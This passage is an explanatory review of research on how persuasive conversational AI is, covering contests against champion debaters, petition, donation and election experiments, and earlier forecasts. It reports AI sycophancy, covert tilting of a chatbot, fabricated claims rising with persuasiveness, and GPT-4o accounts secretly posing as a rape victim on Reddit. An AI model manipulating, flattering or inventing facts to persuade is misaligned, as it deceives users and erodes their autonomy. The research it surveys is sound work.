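# The uncertain long-run effects of highly persuasive AI on politics, business and everyday life

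## What AI persuaders are and what a long-run prediction has to estimate

An AI persuader is a conversational AI system that moves people towards a belief or a choice. It may do this because someone instructed it to, because of its training, or as a side effect of ordinary help. Any general-purpose chatbot can be an AI persuader, and more than a billion people now use chatbots. In experiments, AI systems change minds more than expert human persuaders do. The effects on elections, markets and private life over ten or twenty years are unknown, because researchers have mostly measured single conversations that they arranged themselves rather than years of everyday use.

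An advertisement or a broadcast gives everyone the same words and cannot answer objections. A canvasser, who knocks on doors or telephones for a cause, can answer them, but only for one household at a time and only until the shift ends. A chatbot can reply to people at something like the scale of a broadcast. It adapts its case to what each person has just written, and it can hold millions of conversations at once without tiring. It also writes much faster than a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), competitive debaters took about 95 seconds over a reply of 54 words, while AI systems produced 294 words in under a second.

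Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, add that a system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among several speechwriters' drafts. It can also repeat its appeals at whatever interval works best. For example, a chatbot can raise the subject of exercise with a patient every morning, while a doctor may see that patient only every few months. They also list handicaps: a chatbot has no body language or first-hand experience (it cannot have eaten at the restaurant it recommends), and people often distrust new technology, though they may also trust a machine more than they should.

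*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated by simulation that a political campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with chatbots, against $100 with its usual methods. The saving is smaller than one might expect when no canvasser has to be paid, because the estimate includes the cost of getting the voter's attention. A chatbot's ability to reply also doesn't guarantee that it will persuade better than a one-way message. In one of the paper's experiments, a chatbot running on a 2024 model moved support for a set of immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved it by 0.35.

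People may also behave differently when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone received replies from the same kind of language model, but some participants believed they were chatting with a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind, and were persuaded more. Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI. The topics may explain the conflicting results (Tomaino's participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening), but nobody has settled the question.

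### Instructed, tilted and incidental influence

Most of the experiments concern systems that a campaign, charity or researcher has prompted to pursue a stated goal. A company can also bias a general-purpose assistant. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) opens with that episode and points out that the bias could be subtler, since a chatbot could favour some sources or arguments over others. Persuasion is covert when users do not know that the system is trying to persuade them.

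AI can also influence people without anyone intending it to. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the language model LaMDA for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. Burtell and Woodside use the case to argue for a definition of AI persuasion that does not require intent. A more ordinary example is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, which developers can produce by accident when they train a model on users' approval.

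These origins matter for prediction because they affect how easily persuasion reaches people and whether it moves them in the same direction. A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot. A tilted assistant already has users, but it must wait for them to raise a relevant topic, or raise it itself and risk being noticed. Sycophancy can occur in any conversation, but it doesn't push everyone the same way. If each user hears that they were right all along, average opinion may stay where it was while people become more set in their disagreements.

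### Terms and units

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing minds through communication. Philosophers call it rational when it gives people reasons they can inspect, as when a chatbot shows a smoker figures on how lungs recover after quitting and the smoker can look them up. Manipulation is persuasion that instead deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. The same chatbot manipulates if it invents the figures or plays on a panic it has stoked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation and separates both from coercion, which takes options away, and from nudging, which changes how they are presented.

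*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. The outcome can be harmful even when the persuasion is sound, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person then develops an eating disorder. Manipulation, in their account, always does harm through its process, whatever the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Their definition of manipulation requires it to be deliberate, but it is often unclear what would count as deliberate in a language model.

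In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, assign them a conversation at random, and question them before and after it. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, gave some a persuasive chat and others a chat about a neutral topic, and asked for the rating again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuaded group finishes at 54 and the neutral group at 42. The effect is 12 points rather than 14, because ratings rose 2 points without persuasion. In a field experiment, researchers assign treatments at random in conditions close to ordinary life. Velez and colleagues built a working AI assistant, let 3,160 people use it for their own purposes for weeks, and randomly varied whether it had a hidden instruction to argue about one policy.

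A percentage point (pp) is one unit on a scale from 0 to 100. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. A 10-point shift in an average rating could come from everybody moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that a tenth of voters have changed sides. Only voters who switch between opposing and supporting would change a result.

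The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers vary, and it lets researchers compare effects across different scales. In a study by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, so one SD was about 1.4 points. When they counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote and everything else as a no, the same conversation shifted this hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. All three figures describe the same effect, so someone reporting it could make it sound larger or smaller by choosing which figure to use.

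### The quantities behind a forecast

A prediction about a whole society needs at least six quantities, and a study of single conversations can supply one of them reasonably well.

- How often persuasive conversations happen. Researchers who pay people to have the conversation have set this number themselves, so their results carry no information about it.
- How far each conversation moves a person. This is what survey experiments are good at, although the figure holds for volunteers who have agreed to pay attention to a stranger.
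- How much of the movement persists. Most researchers ask their last question minutes after the chat ends, before much forgetting can take place.
- Whether repeated doses add up. One conversation cannot show whether the tenth would move a person as far as the first, or at all.
- What rivals do. The comparison group chats about something neutral, so nobody argues the other side.
- How people adapt. A participant who meets the persuader once has no time to grow suspicious of it, or to grow dependent on it.

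The first quantity may well be the most important. Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments ensure that people receive the message and measure whether they accept it. Outside experiments, people seem to receive political messages from chatbots only rarely. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a week of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. Small percentages of a very large number of conversations can still amount to many people, but those people probably already follow politics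 and have the views that are hardest to shift.

The available evidence on persistence shows that results depend heavily on when researchers measure the effect. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect after five weeks was 0.21 scale points, a little over half its initial size. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months and found about a seventh of the effect left. The two studies used different models, topics and countries, so their results can't simply be combined into a single decay curve.

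Survey experiments may also understate how persuasive AI could be. Velez and colleagues note that they leave out repetition and familiarity, both of which could make a real assistant more persuasive than a laboratory one. People may trust a system that has information about them and has been useful for months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect depends on what the AI conversation replaces. A voter might otherwise have read a misleading leaflet or heard nothing, and the net effect on society depends on which is more common. They also ask who will have access to the strongest systems, because equally strong persuaders on both sides of a question may largely cancel out, while a strong one on only one side will not. Combining these factors into an estimate requires many assumptions.

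### What people expected between 2020 and 2023

The early forecasts predate nearly all of this evidence, and their authors disagreed mainly about which quantity would change.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk labelled as speculation, focused on how well persuasion would work. It lists six kinds of tool, including systems that test and refine propaganda, recommendation feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Kokotajlo argued that data and fast feedback would make such tools effective. Many persuasive strategies succeed only after long refinement on similar targets, which no human has time for, but a system with access to millions of conversations could find the version that works. Language models would also make it easy to measure even something as subtle as a user's ideology, and then to use that measure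 as a training target. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve slowly, defences to improve as well, and societies to become moderately worse at reasoning together. Ideologies with the most money and data would get the best tools, so the world would end up with fewer, stronger ideologies. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

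Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, was more sceptical about short encounters, because canvassing and propaganda had small measured effects and evolution would have selected against people who were easy to manipulate. Barnes thought a spouse or close friend probably shapes someone's views far more than any leaflet does, but that such personal time is scarce. AI companions, tutors and assistants could supply that kind of attention to everyone. A system would not need to convert anyone permanently in one sitting if it could get people to trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wore off.

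Barnes gave probabilities for this, but called them "very made-up". Each is the chance that a capability would be possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over months. Barnes gave 15% to an avatar that half of the people warned about it would still come to trust over their other sources. A companion as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner got 30%, as did an assistant that people would let filter their news. Barnes feared that beliefs could become locked in, with stable authoritarian rule in some places and, elsewhere, groups too isolated from one another to keep cooperating. Barnes thought this could happen without anyone intending it, because training on customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

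In March 2023, Burtell and Woodside stressed the cost and scale of AI persuasion. They argued that once personal persuasion no longer required people to deliver it, power would shift towards whoever had the money, data and technical skill, and opinion could change across millions of people faster than institutions could respond. They also argued that if most persuasion came from machines, people's beliefs might come to follow those of a few systems and the small group running them, and people would lose some control over their own future.

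The best-known prediction comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who posted on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, with possibly "some very strange outcomes". The post, which University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, offers no mechanism, and Fox News noted at the time that Altman had not elaborated on the outcomes. He described a mechanism two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. By October 2025 he was worried about a single model that the whole world talks to, which keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something" with no intention behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade.

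Forecasters were right about how skilled AI persuaders would become, at least in text, but their predictions about reach have not come true so far. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in elections and on social media and found hardly any. He attributes this to a difference in attention, which study participants volunteer and other people do not. His search did not cover the slow influence of an assistant that someone consults every day, which Barnes, and Altman in his later predictions, expected to be the source of trouble.

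## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Researchers have not always found AI systems more persuasive than people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people. According to Tadepalli, the seven results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI system held a conversation or wrote a single message. It remained unclear how a recent model would do in conversation against people who are good at persuasion.

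Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a team centred on the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested AI against the best human persuaders they could recruit, whom they paid to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations in total. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data, so readers can check that they didn't pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

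In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy position before and after a conversation. Software randomly assigned each of them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral control chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue mainly from facts and evidence. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and they could leave after the second exchange. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not get help from a chatbot.

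### The human persuaders

As a baseline, the team hired 132 ordinary members of Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. To find natural talent, they also ran a four-round elimination tournament there over three weeks. It drew 1,154 members, and roughly the top tenth were invited into the main experiment.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They had three weeks' notice and chose the policy positions by voting on which they could argue most persuasively. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

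Everyone except the baseline group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching the AI systems.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Shift against control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
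| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, plus about £10 a conversation | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, making them roughly 50% more persuasive than the debaters were before coaching. Champion debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, less than the AI systems' lead over the champions.

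Averages could hide a few people who are more persuasive than AI, so the team also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, about four points below the AI average. Each person held only a modest number of conversations, so the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, a few people appeared to beat the AI systems, but fewer than would be expected by chance.

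The AI systems also led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among people who began relatively opposed to the position (8.7 points) than among those who began relatively favourable (3.7 points) and so had less room to move.

### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment tested fundraising, the canvassers' own job. Their company, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus from the study. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

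Compared with people who had the control chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave larger amounts. People also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

Linch thinks the researchers overstate this result, because what people do with fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The comparison was fair, since the canvassers and Claude faced the same small stakes, but the gap could well be different when someone has to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account.

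Petitions are a slightly more demanding test. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A persuasive AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. No human persuaders took part, but the effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those in earlier studies of face-to-face canvassing.

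More surprisingly, changing people's attitudes and getting them to act seemed to require different strategies. In the second experiment, the team gave the models eight sets of instructions. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting a model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

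The researchers suggest that the changes in attitude and the extra signatures came from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already wants to protect trees doesn't need more facts about them, but may not have got round to signing a petition.

Across the different models and instructions, effects on attitudes had almost no correlation with effects on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). But the first experiment compared only 15 conditions and the second only eight, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The results for how much people felt they had learned are more convincing. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation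 between reported learning and the effect on signing was −0.15. Both correlations were nearly the same in the second experiment.

This means forecasters cannot convert an attitude effect into votes or donations by multiplying it by a constant. It also means a campaign could gain a lot from AI persuaders without changing any minds, by using them to mobilize its inactive supporters.

### What remained after months

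In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part in their contests, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI systems' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

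People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

The remaining effect of two points is small, but it is evidence that the original change in opinion was real. If participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, there would be little reason for any effect to last for months. It is also evidence against the worry that people give way to fast, fact-heavy persuasion without thinking it through and soon return to their earlier views. The AI systems kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, so opinions changed by the AI systems' rapid, lengthy text were at least no quicker to revert than those changed by humans.

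### Why the AI systems won

The second experiment tested two ways of closing the gap. One was to coach the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back to train with a tool built around the AI persuaders that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

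After two four-hour sessions they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI systems' lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead of 4.6 points over uncoached debaters in the table comes from pooling the AI systems' results across three experiments.)

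The other intervention was to hold back the AI. In some conversations the researchers made the models write at the debaters' pace and length, with about 92 seconds and 55 words for each message. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the team reset the limit every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the sample already complete and M is the model's average length so far, the limit for the remaining messages is

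(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p).

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, it would have to aim for 45 words from then on.

Under these restrictions, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The restrictions changed both the speed and the length of replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

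The researchers think the AI systems lost information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Unrestricted models made about 37 such claims and restricted ones about 12. Participants' ratings of their partner fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and about half as much for how well they felt understood.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team detected no advantage from being an AI. Making more claims was also associated with greater persuasion among the humans.

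Competing on facts, where a machine might be expected to win, doesn't seem to be why the human persuaders lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's own values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI systems led them by 6.0 points.

It is less clear why making more claims should persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of points as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, although the right explanation affects whether very fast argument respects a listener's autonomy.

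### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The instruction to argue from facts came from an earlier and much larger study. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They wanted to know how much a model's persuasiveness depends on its size, training, instructions and the information it has about the listener.

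Size helped moderately, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a base model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the team assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points after OpenAI post-trained them differently, which is more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add on the study's trend line.

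The team also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one, which is close to the procedure Burtell and Woodside described in 2023. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' 7.3-point persuasive effect. Training those models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no measurable gain.

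Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, became more persuasive when a reward model chose its replies, rising from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. If so, the safeguards in large companies' products would do little to stop a determined propagandist.

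The complete system was not small, though, because the reward model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. Building the system also required tens of thousands of conversations labelled with their results, which few people have. The UK AI Security Institute is withholding most transcripts from the contest with the debaters partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

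The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to emphasise facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that persuasion researchers have favoured worked less well than simply telling the models to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long, non-judgemental exchange about personal experience.

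Across all the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The gain per claim probably shrinks as more claims are added. At a constant rate, cutting an AI persuader from 37 claims to 12 would have reduced its effect by 7.5 points, but in the contest with the debaters the reduction was 4.2 points.

### Tailoring the message

Personalisation, in which a system uses what it knows about someone to find the argument that will work on that person, contributed very little in the 19-model study, though it is what many people have worried about most. Hackenburg and colleagues put people's initial opinions and their explanations of them into the models' instructions. In other conditions, they trained the models on such data together with nine further facts, including age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of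 8.5.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on what schools should teach. One group read a generic message, and a second read a message tailored to their characteristics and beliefs. A third had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a conversation in which the model asked questions to help them find their own reasons to reconsider. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor interaction clearly beat the generic message. The questioning approach was often the weakest.

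The two studies' findings on conversation may be compatible, although they appear to disagree. In the 19-model study, a chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A 41% advantage on effects as small as those Argyle and colleagues measured would be 1.0 to 1.6 points, and they calculated that their experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points.

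The evidence on personalisation is consistent, but it covers a fairly thin kind. A party affiliation and a paragraph of explanation are much less than an assistant might gather from a year of someone's questions about work, health and money. Argyle and colleagues allow that some harder-to-obtain information might make more difference, and that background knowledge may matter only where it helps to create a personal bond. These results are therefore a reason to be sceptical about targeting voters by demographic profile, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that has gathered information about its user over time.

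### Doubts about facts as the explanation

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on university fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations about fees increased support for the immigrants' side by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, although a seven-turn chat takes much more of a person's time. In the group's 2025 study, a chatbot and a video had done equally well. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

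The team reused the fact-heavy instructions from the 19-model study, but on average these were no more persuasive than a plain request to persuade. GPT-5's effect was 11 points with the fact-heavy instructions and 20 with the plain request. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the fact-heavy instructions. Claude and Grok did slightly better with them, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

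When another model rated the transcripts, the use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with a change. That may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to somebody who is already starting to agree.

These two results mean that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make every model more persuasive, and that the close relationship between claims and persuasion in the contest with the debaters might not hold elsewhere. But neither result shows that information is unimportant. The researchers rated how prominent sources and numbers were on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims, and a late-2025 model may offer plenty of facts without being told to.

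Other evidence suggests that the content of the arguments matters more than any authority people grant a machine. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human expert.

### Persuasion and accuracy

If the number of claims persuades people, a persuader has an incentive to keep making them whether or not they are true. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. With fact-heavy instructions, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with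 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than the earlier one the team compared it with, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 percentage points lower.

According to AIhub, co-author David Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If he is right, the falsehoods are a by-product and don't themselves make the chatbot more persuasive. One part of the experiment supports this explanation. When the team told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

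The team also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal data. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation of around ten minutes, and 30% of them, or six or seven, would be false or misleading, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

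Listeners are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much.

The trade-off seems avoidable, however. Training the open-source models on successful conversations didn't make them more persuasive, but it did make them 4.9 percentage points more accurate. Some of the models that beat the debaters were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on what developers choose to train for. A developer or campaign that cares only about changing opinions won't learn from its audience's reactions that the model's claims are inaccurate.

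### What a paid text chat leaves out

All of these experiments took place in writing, where an AI system can produce 300 words in under a second. The AI systems' lead might shrink or vanish in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 37 claims much faster than anybody else and a canvasser at the door can also use their face and voice. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two findings that suggest otherwise: political messages persuade only slightly better on video than in text, and attentive listening added nothing to persuasion in video conversations. Neither finding came from a test of humans against AI systems in spoken conversation.

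The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Friends, doctors and colleagues can draw on an existing relationship, and the experiments don't show that an AI system would beat them.

Paying participants is probably a bigger problem, because people may not give as much attention outside a study. Participants in the 19-model study could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Even so, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say the difficulty of getting such attention is perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life. A covertly persuasive assistant that people used for eight weeks had little effect on their political views.

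Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the real world than to the experiments, and places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. That estimate covers a much wider range of skills than the experiments tested, including building relationships, holding attention and inventing new ideologies.

Linch also mentions that experiments might understate AI's persuasive ability, because practical and ethical constraints make it hard to bring out that ability fully in a laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's tests, where contractors rated written arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o had ranked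 at about the 78th percentile.

The experiments also did not test whether repeated attempts to persuade someone on the same issue have a cumulative effect. Many participants in the contest with the debaters returned for further sessions, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time.

Finally, each persuader talked alone to a separate listener, and nobody argued the other side. The champion debaters never debated the AI systems, so they had no chance to use their training in rebuttal, and no one was there to point out which of the 37 claims were false.

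## Chatbots and voters in the elections of 2024 to 2026

The contests with debaters and canvassers were about policies and charities. Voters' choice of candidate should be harder to change, because most voters already support a party, know the main candidates and hear from both sides until they vote.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can persuade voters around real elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a language model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to stay respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences. They ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts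 ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and on the Canadian and Polish national elections of 2025. Participants knew that the AI system would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In the American election, the conversations raised support for the promoted candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They worked better on people who had opposed that candidate than on existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and at least 10 on the Massachusetts measure.

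The AI systems that beat the debaters moved opinions on British policies by about 13 points. They were at least a year newer than the ones in the American experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Voters' familiarity with the choice probably explains some of it too. Trump was running for president for the third time, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about a law on psychedelics. The Canadian and Polish results fit this explanation less well, since those were also prominent national contests. Weaker attachment to parties could be the reason, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

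AEI puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. This compares one advertisement with one six-minute conversation, which takes about twelve times as long as a television advertisement, commonly 30 seconds, so the advertisement has the larger effect per minute. Twelve advertisements in a row wouldn't have twelve times the effect, so the conversation may still be the better use of six minutes. But campaigns have no way to buy six minutes of conversation with a voter as they can buy 30 seconds of advertising during a football match.

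David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the findings contradict the usual belief that political opinions are extremely hard to change. The results for Canada, Poland and Massachusetts support him. The American presidential result fits that belief better, since volunteers' views moved only slightly after six minutes with a chatbot.

About a third of the effect remained a month later. If that fraction held for likely Trump voters, their 3.9-point shift would have shrunk to about 1.3 points. Fading matters less in an election than in most kinds of persuasion because the change only has to last until the vote. A campaign could avoid much of the loss by holding its conversations in the final days, but it would miss everyone who votes early.

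The chatbots had little effect on whether people intended to vote at all, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*. AI persuaders may still be able to raise turnout, since these models seldom made explicit calls to vote. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, helping people plan when and how to act was among the best ways to get signatures. A chatbot told to help supporters find their polling station might therefore raise turnout more than one told to argue about candidates.

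Lin and colleagues also sorted the models' messages into 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, as it was in the contests with debaters, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. Most of the factual claims were accurate, but across countries and models, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told both to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. Chatbots with identical instructions may therefore give voters on one side worse information than voters on the other.

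### Campaigns that text with AI

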